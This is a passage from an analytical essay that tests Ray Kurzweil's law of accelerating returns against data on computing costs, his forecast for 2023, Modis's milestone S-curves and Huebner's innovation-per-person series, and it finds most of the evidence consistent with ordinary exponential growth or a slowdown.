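and justifies the logarithm by a network effect: if the internet doubles in size, it serves twice as many people, but its value to each of them rises only a little. The appendix gives the solution as exp(eᵗ), which is a slip. That function solves the equation without its first term, and the correct solution, as Sandberg has it for an equivalent equation, is exp(eᵗ − 1). Both are double exponentials, so nothing depends on the error.

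Like a hyperbola, a double exponential soon exceeds any physical limit, so finite resources are no reason to prefer it to a hyperbola. The double exponential in the earlier table of growth cases passes 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, after about 260 years.

Sandberg raises a more serious objection. In the appendix, N grows exponentially regardless of knowledge. But better technology makes the economy richer, which allows more spending on computing. If N rises with any positive power of W, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date. Even N ∝ W^0.1 is enough, because the equation then becomes dW/dt ∝ W^1.1.

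This seems right, since Kurzweil's essay says that people devote more resources to a technology because it has become more effective. That makes resources depend on knowledge, but his equation for N makes them depend only on the date. If resources do depend on knowledge, knowledge stays finite only if they rise no faster than about its logarithm, and the appendix gives no reason to expect that. Kurzweil's verbal statement of the law therefore implies hyperbolic growth more naturally than the double exponential he derives from it.

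### The record of computing costs

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, showing how much computing speed $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. On a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth makes a straight line, the points curve upwards. According to Kurzweil, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

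The technology researcher Ilkka Tuomi disputed such figures. According to a summary by the economist Arnold Kling, Tuomi found that the data tend to show a doubling time of perhaps three years, whether they measure transistors on a chip or the cost of computing, instead of the 18 months in popular versions of Moore's law. Between 2000 and 2045, computing power would rise about 33,000-fold if it doubled every three years, a billionfold if it doubled every 18 months and 35-trillionfold if it doubled every year. Tuomi also objected to treating these gains as coming from outside the economy, which is how the appendix treats N.

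Kurzweil responds to such criticism by saying that Moore's law is too narrow a target. He had already argued in his 2001 essay that the right measure is computing speed per unit of cost, because it reflects improvements in the design of computers as well as in their chips. This argument addresses the objection about transistors but not the one about costs.

Estimates of how fast computing costs have fallen depend on how one measures them. The official US price index for computers, adjusted for general inflation, fell by 23% a year between 1969 and 2004, so prices halved every three years, as Tuomi says. Nordhaus estimates a fall of between 50% and 58% a year, or a halving every 1.2 to 1.4 years. (These are continuous rates, at which a fall of 69% a year halves the price in one year.) The estimates differ largely because Nordhaus measures how fast computers perform standard tasks, whereas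 economists usually estimate quality from characteristics such as memory and processor speed.

Nordhaus collected data on 253 devices, starting with pencil-and-paper arithmetic. One unit of computing power is that of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. Because early machines could only add, the series links several tests, from addition speed to modern benchmarks. To check the series for drift, a colleague ran a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a personal computer. The result was within about 15% of what the series implied, after computing power had risen several hundred billionfold.

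The trends by decade do not show smooth acceleration:

| Period | Fall in the cost of computing per year | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over 100 years |
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 1.1 years |

The largest change was a break in the trend around 1944, when electronic computers began to replace mechanical ones. Progress then slowed for three decades before jumping again in the mid-1980s. Kurzweil was about right that computing power per dollar was doubling every year in 2001. But his three-year doubling time before 1950 looks much too short for most of that period, and the later figures could reflect a few jumps as easily as steady acceleration.

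The most careful statistical support for Kurzweil comes from *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011). The paper uses six series, one for performance and one for cost in each of data storage, transmission and calculation. Five go back to the nineteenth century, and each includes only technologies that set a record in their time. None of the six fit ordinary exponential growth, because doubling times had become shorter.

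Nagy and colleagues could not tell which faster curve was right. They compared a hyperbola, a double exponential and a pair of ordinary exponentials joined at a single break, using a score that penalizes extra parameters. The pair of exponentials scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the hyperbola scored better than the double exponential in four, but all of these differences were too small to be decisive. The curves nearly coincide over the years with data and diverge widely afterwards, and Nagy and colleagues warn that a good fit to the past is an unreliable guide to the future.

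These results are strong evidence that information technology improved faster at the end of the twentieth century than at the beginning, but much weaker evidence for Kurzweil's law, since a single speedup followed by steady growth fits about as well. Nagy and colleagues disliked the single-speedup model because allowing one unexplained break gives no reason to rule out another. Still, later data fit that model better than further acceleration. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, find that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly, but more slowly since the mid-2010s.

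### The forecast for 2023

The appendix also contains a formula that makes the forecast easy to test. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 will buy, then

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

This is a double exponential fitted to the twentieth-century machines. Its doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000 and 0.9 years in 2023. It predicts that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2023, Kurzweil's estimate of the capacity of a human brain, and 10²⁶ around 2049, the capacity of ten billion brains.

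Computers fell well short of the first target. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), Kurzweil said the latest machine on his chart, a Google chip from 2023, performed 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.35 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay marking twenty years since the book, also concludes from Kurzweil's data that the forecast was two orders of magnitude too high.

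Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* provides independent figures that agree with this. It estimates how much computing performance the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought since 2023. It multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so dividing the result by eight gives the speed for the simple 8-bit calculations that many AI systems use.

| Date | Kurzweil's formula, per $1,000 | Reached, per $1,000 | Shortfall |
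|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, Kurzweil's data | 10¹⁶ | 1.35 × 10¹⁴ | about 75-fold |
| Early 2023, average AI chip | 10¹⁶ | 7 × 10¹³ | about 140-fold |
| End of 2025, average AI chip | 10¹⁷ | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | about 600-fold |
| End of 2025, best AI chip | 10¹⁷ | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | about 240-fold |

Adjusting for inflation since 2005 would reduce each shortfall by a factor of less than two. But counting 8-bit calculations makes the shortfalls look smaller, because most earlier computers worked with longer numbers.

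Because Kurzweil's curve is so steep, the hundredfold shortfall put the hardware only about six years behind his formula, which had predicted the 2023 level for 2017. By the end of 2025 it was seven to nine years behind. If performance per dollar keeps growing at Epoch AI's average rate of 49% a year, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second in about 2034 with the best chips and 2036 with average ones. At that rate, it will buy about 2 × 10¹⁸ calculations per second in 2049, roughly sixty million times less than Kurzweil forecast.

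Kurzweil's other forecasts have also tended to be right about the direction and too early about the date. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, volunteers on the forum LessWrong judged in 2012 that 42% of his predictions for 2009 were true, and in 2020 that 24% of those for 2019 were. But many of the failed predictions for 2009 had come true by 2020.

Kurzweil has also changed how he describes the trend. In the 2024 interview with Science Friday, he calls it "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph", which means exponential rather than double-exponential growth. The interview gives the total gain since 1939 as 75 quadrillionfold, but its start and end points imply about 20 quadrillion, the figure in Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity*. The lower figure amounts to 54 doublings in 84 years, or one every 19 months. *The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024), by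 the investor Steve Jurvetson, extends Kurzweil's chart back to the 1890s and shows a 10²¹-fold gain, an average of one doubling every 22 months.

The chart does support Kurzweil's claim that new paradigms take over from old ones. Jurvetson shows the lead passing from Intel's processors to Nvidia's graphics chips (GPUs) and then towards chips designed for AI. But these successors have sustained rapid exponential growth without speeding it up. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* finds a doubling time of 2.5 years for GPUs in general and 2.1 years for those used in machine learning. The more recent growth of 49% a year means a doubling every 1.7 years, about the same pace as in the 1950s and slower than in the 1990s.

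*Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* (2023), a post on LessWrong, defends Kurzweil's original curve. It argues that each paradigm follows an S-curve, so a trend fitted only to recent chips will reflect the slowdown at the end of one paradigm and miss the rise of the next. During the past century, extrapolating an ordinary exponential would have produced forecasts that were too low. The post adds a 2023 graphics card to Kurzweil's chart and finds the trend intact. However, the card is more than a hundred times below the value given by the formula in the appendix, a gap that is easy to overlook on a chart covering about twenty orders of magnitude.

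According to the post, performance per dollar should rise about a thousandfold between 2023 and 2030 if the double exponential holds, and about tenfold if growth is exponential. At a constant percentage rate, that would mean a 15-fold or a 2.5-fold rise by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the actual rise was 2.5-fold, so growth has so far matched the ordinary exponential. Growth did speed up in 2025, when a new generation of Nvidia chips came into wide use, and a new paradigm could still arrive before 2030.

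Meanwhile, quarterly spending on the chips in Epoch AI's data grew sixteenfold, from about $4 billion to $60 billion, between early 2023 and the end of 2025. In Kurzweil's model, sixteen times the resources would produce sixteen times the growth rate. Nothing like that has happened, although AI chips are only part of spending on computing and some of the money may take years to affect new designs.

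The extra spending and better chips together raised the amount of computing power bought each quarter about fortyfold. AI developers can buy more chips instead of waiting for cheaper ones, so Kurzweil's missed forecast of how much computing power $1,000 would buy is weak evidence against his separate forecast that AI will reach human level by 2029.

### Computing and the rest of technology

Even if computing costs could be forecast perfectly, they might not measure innovation in general. Kurzweil claims that the law covers technology as a whole, and his book includes similar charts for memory chips, internet hosts, genetic databases and other fields. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* argues that he picked favourable examples and left out the many technologies that have not followed the law.

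Batteries and air travel are exceptions. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agrees that exponential trends are surprisingly common in technology, but it quotes the book *The Second Machine Age* as saying that batteries have not improved exponentially because they are chemical devices, not digital ones. *Halfway to the Singularity* points out that the fastest ordinary means of transport has barely changed in speed since the first passenger jets, about seventy years ago.

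Nordhaus estimates that computing productivity rose by around 3% a year from the era of manual arithmetic to the early twentieth century, probably close to the average for the whole economy. After 1945 it improved more than ten times as fast, but the economy did not speed up to match. The trend in computing costs since then is therefore mostly evidence about an unusual industry.

Computing also gets cheaper for reasons other than invention. Epoch AI values Google's AI chips at what they cost Google, but Nvidia's at their selling price, which includes a large profit margin. This difference explains part of the apparent advantage of Google's chips. A price war could therefore improve performance per dollar without any new idea.

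A broader measure is productivity, which counts every kind of innovation in proportion to its economic importance. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that US productivity rose by 112% between 1950 and 1984 but by only 73% between 1985 and 2019. Growth also slowed within the second period, from 36% between 1990 and 2004 to 18% between 2005 and 2019. Computing costs kept falling at their old pace for about a decade after the mid-2000s, so slower progress in digital technology, an explanation Coyle and Hampton considered, doesn't fit the timing of the slowdown.

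Kurzweil could reply that productivity statistics miss much of the value of digital goods, or that computing must pass a threshold, such as human-level AI, before it transforms other industries. Neither reply is unreasonable, but in making the second he would give up the claim that acceleration is already visible across technology and rely instead on what AI will do once it arrives.

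## Historical milestones and Modis's S-curve

Kurzweil also looks beyond computers for evidence that change of every kind is accelerating. He points to the gaps between major turning points in history, from the first cells to the internet, which shrink towards the present. His dates come largely from the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, but Modis had concluded from them that the acceleration was about to end.

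### From 302 events to one curve

Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, looked for a single law describing change from the big bang to the present. He gathered 13 lists of major events, containing 302 dates in total. The sources included Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History, the astronomer Carl Sagan and the Nobel-winning biochemist Paul Boyer, and Modis compiled the thirteenth list himself.

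Modis sorted the dates into time buckets that were wider for older dates, choosing the widths so that each bucket held one cluster. He took the peak of each cluster as a milestone, which gave him a merged list of 28. The list begins with the big bang, includes the first multicellular life, stone tools, agriculture and the steam engine, and ends with the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dates to 1995. Taking one date from each of these widening buckets tends to produce gaps that lengthen smoothly into the past, so the merged list looks tidier than the original lists.

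Modis then estimated how much "complexity" each milestone had added to the world. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and assumed that all 28 were about equally important. This gives

complexity added = constant / years until the next milestone

If the constant is 1, the industrial revolution added 1/123, or 0.008, because modern physics followed 123 years later. The milestone that combines DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy added 1/45, or 0.022. "Complexity" here measures only how short the gaps between milestones are, so a rise in it means more major innovations per year in absolute terms. Nobody can calculate how much complexity an innovation added until the next one arrives.

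Modis fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to these values, plotting them against each milestone's number, from 1 to 28, instead of its date. On the exponential curve, each gap is about 47% as long as the one before. The logistic fit follows the slope of an S-curve, so the gaps shrink to a minimum of about 38 years around 1990 and then lengthen again. Because the curve is symmetrical, Modis inferred that the universe is roughly halfway through its life.

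Modis preferred the logistic partly because the exponential soon puts milestones only days apart, which he considered contrary to common sense. The logistic also fitted better, with a confidence level of 70% against 30%. Each figure is the chance that a correct curve would miss the data by at least this much, not the probability that the curve is right, and a 30% chance is no reason to reject the exponential. The table, calculated from the merged dates and the fitted curves, compares the two curves on the most recent gaps.

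| Gap | Actual years | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance to industrial revolution | 316 | 276 | 210 |
| Industrial revolution to modern physics | 123 | 130 | 108 |
| Modern physics to DNA, transistor and nuclear energy | 50 | 61 | 62 |
| DNA, transistor and nuclear energy to internet | 45 | 29 | 42 |
| Internet to next milestone | unknown in 2002 | 13 | 38 |

The logistic fits clearly better only for the 45 years before the internet. Both ends of that gap come from Modis's list, since the only other list to cover the twentieth century was Sagan's, which has a single entry for the whole period. The case for an S-curve therefore depends heavily on one person's judgement that nothing between 1950 and 1995 deserved a place. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) concedes that the fits are too uncertain to take seriously.

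Modis also tried the method on 13 events chosen by another writer, Richard Coren. This put the peak around 1860, which Modis considered exceptionally good agreement with 1990. The two dates are close on a scale of 15 billion years, but an error of 130 years would make the method useless for forecasting the next century.

### The same dates as a countdown

Kurzweil's chart, "Countdown to Singularity", plots the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fall close to a straight line that descends towards the present. Kurzweil calls the trend exponential, but Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, points out that it is hyperbolic. Using Modis's merged dates, Korotayev finds

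milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where t is the date. Each gap is then about half of the time left before 2029, when the rate becomes infinite.

Modis's exponential has the same property, because it is exponential in the number of the milestone, not in time. If the first gap after the internet is 13.4 years and each later gap is 47% as long as the one before, the gaps add up to about 25 years, so an endless series of milestones would have to occur before about 2020. This is a version of the runaway case that Kurzweil rejects in his appendix.

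Korotayev's formula fits almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.999, but almost any list of events that runs up to the present will give a high correlation on logarithmic scales. An event 1,000 years ago cannot be followed by a gap of more than 1,000 years, so the gaps must shrink as the events become more recent.

Korotayev also expects the rate of change to stay finite. He thinks 2029 more likely marks an inflection point, after which change will slow down. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* notes that Modis's milestone dates could fit either the first half of a logistic curve or the approach to a singularity. Kurzweil's forecast requires the gaps between milestones to keep shrinking, so later milestones provide a better test of it than the fit to earlier ones.

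### Milestones after 1995

The exponential curve predicts successive gaps of 13.4, 6.3, 3.0, 1.4 and 0.7 years between milestones after the internet. The logistic curve predicts 38, 45 and 69 years for the first three gaps. The 2002 article counted the gaps from 2000, which put the first logistic date in 2038, but under Modis's definition the first gap begins with the internet in 1995. His later papers count from 1995, which moves that date to 2033.

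In a 2020 update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis says that the exponential would have produced milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. Some accounts say five milestones instead of three, probably because a table in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) gives the first five exponential dates as 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. Three is correct as of the update, but by now the exponential would have produced infinitely many.

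If nothing since 1995 comes close to filling the list, this rules out gaps that halve every time, but not gaps that shrink more slowly. Korotayev's hyperbola also does badly, since counting from 1995 it predicts milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026.

In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) adds one more milestone, the emergence of AI in 2023, and counts it as comparable in importance to the internet. It came 28 years after the previous milestone. The exponential had predicted a gap of 13 years and the logistic a gap of 38, so the logistic forecast was closer, though its date was ten years too late.

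But 28 years is also much shorter than the previous gap of 45. By Modis's own dates, the gaps were still shrinking in 2023, and the peak he had placed around 1990 had not yet come. His new fit moves the peak to about the present and puts the next milestone in 2050–2052, so the slowdown is still a forecast, as it was in 2002. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) suggests that the next milestone may be a cluster of advances in bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing, and that it will add less complexity than AI.

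Modis suggests that slowing population growth caused the peak in complexity. In his fit to world population, the yearly increase peaked in 1997, about 25 years before complexity did, and new people need about that long to start contributing. He accepts that this is not proof. His explanation also conflicts with Kremer's model, in which a population that grows more slowly still produces more innovations than before.

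### Who decides what counts

For the 2025 list, Modis wrote to more than 100 Nobel laureates. Two laureates and two other scientists each suggested one or two additions. Full lists of milestones came from Sagan, Boyer, Modis with a colleague, and ChatGPT, whose 25 suggestions Modis checked and edited. Sagan's and Boyer's lists predate modern AI, so the decision to include AI as a milestone depended on the other contributors.

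The way a list groups events affects the result as much as the choice of events does. Modis treats nuclear energy, the transistor and DNA as one milestone. If we split it into the atomic bomb (1945), the transistor (1947) and the structure of DNA (1953), the gap between the first two is two years. Under his formula, that would mean nuclear energy added 14 times as much complexity as the internet, and that change was fastest in 1945.

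The same problem affects AI. If everything from the chatbots of 2022 to the systems of 2026 is one milestone, the next gap has just begun and could still be long. But if a historian counts chatbots in 2023 and AI agents in 2026 as separate milestones, the gap between them is three years, and a singularity seems to be on schedule again. Modis defends treating milestones as equals on the grounds that each reshaped later human development. But an advance as a whole and two or three of its parts could all meet that standard, so it does not settle whether to count them as one milestone or several.

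The effect is most extreme in early cosmic history. Modis's list combines the big bang, quarks, protons and atoms in one entry, although the first protons formed within a fraction of a second. Listing them separately would make the first second the most eventful in the universe's history. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, finds that cosmic development slowed for a few billion years after the big bang, which is hard to reconcile with a single accelerating trend since then.

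The biologist PZ Myers objected to Kurzweil's choice of mammals, primates and humans as milestones. These are steps in our own ancestry, and a similar list for cows would match ours for the first few billion years. Part of the crowding of recent milestones may come from dividing our own lineage more and more finely.

Modis's 2025 analysis largely avoids this objection because it begins with the domestication of fire, 700,000 years ago. He says dropping the earlier milestones barely changes the result, since the forecasts depend mainly on the six from the Renaissance onwards. But six milestones have only five gaps between them, which is very little data to fit a curve with three adjustable parameters.

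Another objection is that people remember recent events better. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has suggested that the apparent acceleration may arise because we remember many recent events and only a few from remote ages. Modis raised the same possibility after someone told him that Facebook was as important as the internet and belonged on his list. He wondered whether anyone would know in a thousand years what either had been, and thought that fading memory alone could explain the exponential pattern.

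By 2025 Modis was less worried about forgotten events. He argued that people are unlikely to forget events of the highest importance, least of all those since the Renaissance. This is reasonable, but people can remember events and still merge them into one milestone. His Renaissance milestone covers the printing press, the European discovery of the Americas and the experimental method of Galileo and Kepler. These are conventionally dated to about 1450, 1492 and 1610, which puts them about 42 and 118 years apart. The shorter gap is about the same as the one between the transistor and the internet.

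Kurzweil answers charges of bias by saying that he plotted 15 separate lists and found the same trend. Modis replies that one of the 15 is his own merged list, which averages 13 of the others. Modis also compiled another of the lists and supplied the dates for Boyer's, and those two lists drew heavily on the remaining 12. One of the sources was a professor's assignment for a biology class.

Agreement among the lists shows that the crowding of milestones is not one person's invention. But the compilers were all looking back from the late twentieth century, so they could share a bias that this agreement cannot rule out.

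Sagan's list is the only one from another author that covers the whole period with its own dates, but it also has an unusual format. It compresses the history of the universe into one calendar year, in which each second represents about 475 years. Sagan lists 11 events for the last 4,800 years, almost exactly one per second, so this part of the list shows no acceleration.

### Is the singularity always near?

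In 2005 the blogger Kevin Drum noticed that Kurzweil's chart stopped about 30 years before the present. He extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should have been arriving about a week apart (*the singularity*, Washington Monthly, 2005).

In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay published on The Technium, Kevin Kelly turns this into a general objection. An exponential curve has no special point, and when plotted up to any date on a linear scale, it seems to shoot upwards just at the end. Kelly argues that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then. Modis makes a similar point about the "knee" at which Kurzweil says exponential growth becomes explosive. Modis moves the knee of one curve from time 70 to time 7 by changing the vertical scale.

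Kelly's point about exponentials is correct, but it doesn't apply to the milestone chart, which shows a hyperbola, a curve with a fixed end date. Drum got his one-week gap between milestones by treating the present as that date. If we instead measure the time left before 2029, as Korotayev does, the gap in 2005 should have been about 12 years.

We can also work out what earlier forecasters would have found from Modis's merged dates and his rule that each gap is 47% as long as the one before.

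| Latest milestone | Previous gap | Implied date of the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial revolution, 1777 | 316 years | 2057 |
| Modern physics, 1900 | 123 years | 2009 |
| DNA, transistor and nuclear energy, 1950 | 50 years | 1994 |
| Internet, 1995 | 45 years | 2035 |
| AI, 2023 | 28 years | 2048 |

If Franklin had chosen the same milestones as Modis, he would have expected the singularity in almost three centuries, not at once. But a list made in the 1790s would probably have included many then-recent events that we no longer consider important, so the last gaps between milestones would have been shorter. Kelly's objection therefore applies to the milestone chart only if the memory objection does too. The table raises a separate problem for the forecast because the implied date has moved back by more than fifty years since 1950.

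### Does every exponential become an S-curve?

Modis also makes a more general argument that doesn't rely on milestones. In logistic growth, the growth rate is proportional both to the size already reached and to the amount left before a ceiling. Modis maintains that all natural growth follows this law and that exponential growth is only its early part. Kurzweil accepts that exponential growth ends but expects the limits to come too late to matter. He titles part of his reply to this criticism "A Virtually Unlimited Limit".

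So the disagreement is about the height of the ceiling, which Modis tries to estimate. When growth reaches 13% of the ceiling, the matching exponential is 15% higher than the S-curve, a difference he thinks people would notice. A trend that still looks exponential must therefore be below that point. But he argues that a process that has completed less than 10% of its growth cannot have much effect on society, just as a seedling less than a tenth of the height of the full-grown tree can still be eaten by rabbits. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis concludes that any trend that seems about to explode can grow only by a further factor of 7 to 10.

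The calculation in the first step is correct, but little besides the analogy supports the second step. Computing already affected society a great deal when Modis made this argument in 2011. Epoch AI found that GPU performance per dollar doubled every 2.5 years, which is a 16-fold rise in a decade. At that rate, computing had probably exceeded his limit by the early 2020s, and it has kept improving since.

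Modis's forecasts from S-curves have a mixed record. A curve fitted to data up to 1988 put the ceiling for AIDS at 2.3% of all US deaths, and later figures confirmed it. But he expected internet use to level off at 72% of people in the United States, about 67% in the European Union and, within ten years, 33% elsewhere. Well over half of the world is now online, more than those ceilings allow. Modis accepted that a new S-curve could begin after a pause, which is sensible but means that growth past a predicted ceiling does not count against the theory.

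World population shows how much the ceiling can depend on the choice of data. Modis fitted an S-curve to population data from the twentieth century and found a ceiling of 9 billion. When he used data going back to the birth of Christ, the ceiling was 1.75 trillion, almost 200 times higher, with an uncertainty of up to 75% either way. He thought even this might be possible in the long run, through a series of further S-curves.

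The reason is that an S-curve far below its ceiling is almost identical to an exponential. Suppose that some technology doubles every two years and will eventually follow a logistic curve:

| Ceiling, relative to today | Shortfall from the exponential today | Years until growth is fastest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10% | 6 |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 20 |
| 1 million times | 0.0001% | 40 |

Careful measurements might detect the 10% shortfall, but no economic or technological data could reveal the other two. So until growth visibly slows, a fitted curve is almost no help in telling whether the slowdown is twenty or forty years away.

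Even a fairly low ceiling can leave room for dramatic change. In 2006, Modis applied a looser version of his rule, with up to a hundredfold growth remaining, to the milestones. This put the midpoint of the S-curve around 2020, with a new milestone every six months. He presented the result as evidence against a singularity, but people living through two changes a year on the scale of the Industrial Revolution would probably have called it a singularity.

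## Huebner's count of innovations per person

Modis had only a few dozen milestones, so adding one could move his peak by decades. Huebner counted thousands of smaller events and divided the total by world population. Adler (2005), in *Entering a dark age of innovation*, reports that Huebner had long noticed promised advances arriving later than predicted, and that he wondered whether technology had a limit.

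Huebner expects people to run out of affordable inventions before they run out of physically possible ones. A perpetual motion machine is physically impossible, but a canal across the United States from the Pacific to the Atlantic is possible, and nobody digs one because it would cost far too much.

Huebner took his events from *The History of Science and Technology*, a chronology by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans with 8,583 entries. He used the 7,198 entries since the end of the Dark Ages. Innovation per person was highest in the 1840s and fell throughout the twentieth century, despite better education and the invention of the computer. In shorter swings, the rate dipped during both world wars and peaked in the late seventeenth century, a time of peace when Newton developed calculus.

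To explain the long rise and fall, Huebner imagines a world with a constant population and a limited stock of worthwhile technologies. People invent little at first because they have little to build on. The rate then rises until they are halfway to the limit and falls as they approach it, which gives a bell curve. He assumes that a larger population makes the bell taller and narrower. With real population figures, the best fit to the years 1453 to 2003 is

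r = 15.11 P^0.3078 exp(−0.00001732 [P^0.3078 (t − 1832)]²)

where r is the number of innovations per year per billion people, P is world population in billions and t is the date. The values below follow from this formula.

| Year | Innovations per billion people | Innovations per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 7 | 4 |
| 1873 | 16 | 21 |
| 1900 | 16 | 26 |
| 1980 | 9 | 41 |
| 2000 | 6 | 36 |
| 2024 | 3 | 23 |

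Innovation per person peaks in 1873, but the absolute count on the same curve keeps rising for another century.

Huebner measures the level of technology by the running total of innovations, and treats the total over all time as the economic limit. He gives only percentages, but the formula puts the limit at about 8,500 events of the kind in the chronology. By his estimate, people had reached 85% of that limit by 2004 and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038. In 2024 the curve falls below the highest rate of the Dark Ages, three innovations per billion people. He told Adler that he was not predicting a new Dark Age. Even at that rate, eight billion people would produce about as many innovations a year as the world did in the 1880s.

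### A decline without a limit

Huebner reasons that without a limit, people would have an ever wider base of technology to build on and would become ever more productive, so innovation per person would rise exponentially. If it falls instead, he argues, there must be a limit.

The premise is much too strong. It amounts to Kremer's simplest model, in which each person contributes more as technology advances. In the versions with a lower φ, technology can also grow without limit while innovation per person stays flat or falls.

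Huebner's own "unlimited" curve is an example. For comparison with the bell curve, he fitted an exponential to the level of technology between 1453 and 1873:

level = 1.960 × 1.006963^(T − 1452)

where T is the year and the level is a percentage of the supposed limit. He did not work out what this curve implies for innovation per person, but his paper contains all the numbers needed. At 0.6963% a year, the level of technology doubles in a century, and so does the yearly number of innovations. World population rose 3.77-fold over the twentieth century, or about 1.3% a year. Innovation per person at the end of the century is therefore 2.00/3.77, or 53%, of what it was at the start. It falls by nearly half on a curve with no limit at all.

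The same curve produces a peak, because innovation per person rises while population grows more slowly than 0.7% a year and falls once it grows faster. By Kremer's figures, population growth passed that rate around 1900, so the peak would have come around then, only a few decades after the bell curve's peak in 1873.

Huebner's argument is stronger than this suggests. He points out that technology kept growing exponentially after 1873 only because population was growing exponentially too. There were far more people in the twentieth century than before, and they had far more knowledge to build on, so we would expect the count to have risen faster than the old 0.7% trend. The table shows how much faster under different assumptions, if technology was growing at 0.7% a year in 1900.

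| Assumption | Yearly count in 2000 (1900 = 1) | Innovation per person in 2000 (1900 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's contribution rises with technology | about 14 | about 4 |
| Each person's contribution is constant | 3.8 | 1 |
| Technology keeps growing at 0.7% a year | 2.0 | 0.53 |
| Huebner's bell curve | 1.4 | 0.38 |

If the chronology is a fair measure, each person contributed far fewer innovations at the end of the century than at the beginning. This is strong evidence against the first assumption, Huebner's version of unlimited technology. But it is hardly evidence for a limit, because the third row assumes no limit and comes fairly close to the bell curve.

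The exponential and the bell curve had barely separated when Huebner wrote. In 2004 the exponential stood at 90% of the supposed limit and the bell curve at 85%. Over the twentieth century, the bell curve gives only about 8% fewer innovations than the exponential. For 2000, the bell curve gives 5.9 innovations per billion people and the exponential about 8.5. Adler reports the actual rate at the time as seven, about halfway between them.

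The estimate of 85% also depends on the shape of the curve. The area under a bell curve is finite, so anyone who fits one will find a limit, whatever the data. If innovation per person levelled off at five per billion people a year instead of falling towards zero, a population of eight billion would add 40 innovations a year indefinitely. The total would then have no limit, and the percentage would have no meaning.

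More strangely, the formula makes the limit on technology proportional to population. A world that stayed at one billion people would eventually make about 6,400 innovations, and one that stayed at two billion would make about 12,900. One could argue that bigger markets make more inventions worth their cost, but Huebner doesn't. Without some such argument, the limit should not double just because the population does.

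His projections can at least be tested in principle. Between 2004 and 2018, the bell curve predicts about 430 further events and the exponential about 780. An updated chronology could show which projection is closer, if its compilers applied the same standard as before.

### Dividing by whom?

Most of the world's population growth in the twentieth century was in poor countries, where few people had the chance to become inventors. Modis (2005) argues in *Discussion of Huebner Article* that innovators are therefore a declining share of the world's population. Innovation per person could then fall even if innovators were as productive as ever.

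This probably explains part of the decline, but not all of it. On the bell curve, the yearly count rose by only about 42% between 1900 and 2000, while the population of the industrial countries roughly doubled, so the count per person still falls when only those countries' populations are included. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports that Woodley (2012) divided the events in the same chronology by the population of developed countries alone, and that the result correlated well with Huebner's series. The number of researchers grew even faster than the population, so innovations per researcher must have fallen further than innovations per person.

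Huebner considers two other denominators and concludes that population is a conservative choice. World GDP per person rose 9.62-fold over the century, 2.55 times as much as population, so dividing by it would make the decline 2.55 times steeper. Dividing by education spending would probably give a similar result. In the United States, education spending per person rose about sixfold in real terms between 1949–50 and 2001–02, while population rose 1.9-fold.

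It makes sense to divide by education spending, which is an input to innovation, but not by GDP per person, which is largely a result of it. If a new technology makes everyone twice as rich, dividing by GDP per person halves the measured rate of innovation. The ninefold rise in income is also hard to reconcile with Huebner's measure. Average income grew by about 2.3% a year in a century when, by his measure, technology grew by about 0.7% a year and was running into a limit. Either the later innovations were worth more than the earlier ones, or people became rich mainly for other reasons, such as accumulating capital and adopting old inventions more widely.

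### What belongs on the list

A count of events gives every entry the same weight. Huebner acknowledges this weakness but thinks it makes his result conservative, because a larger share of recent entries are improvements to existing technology. His example is the space shuttle, which has 37 entries between 1981 and 2003, although only the first flight demonstrated something new. He is right about the direction of the bias, but it is small in this case, because the 37 entries are about 4% of the events the bell curve gives for those years.

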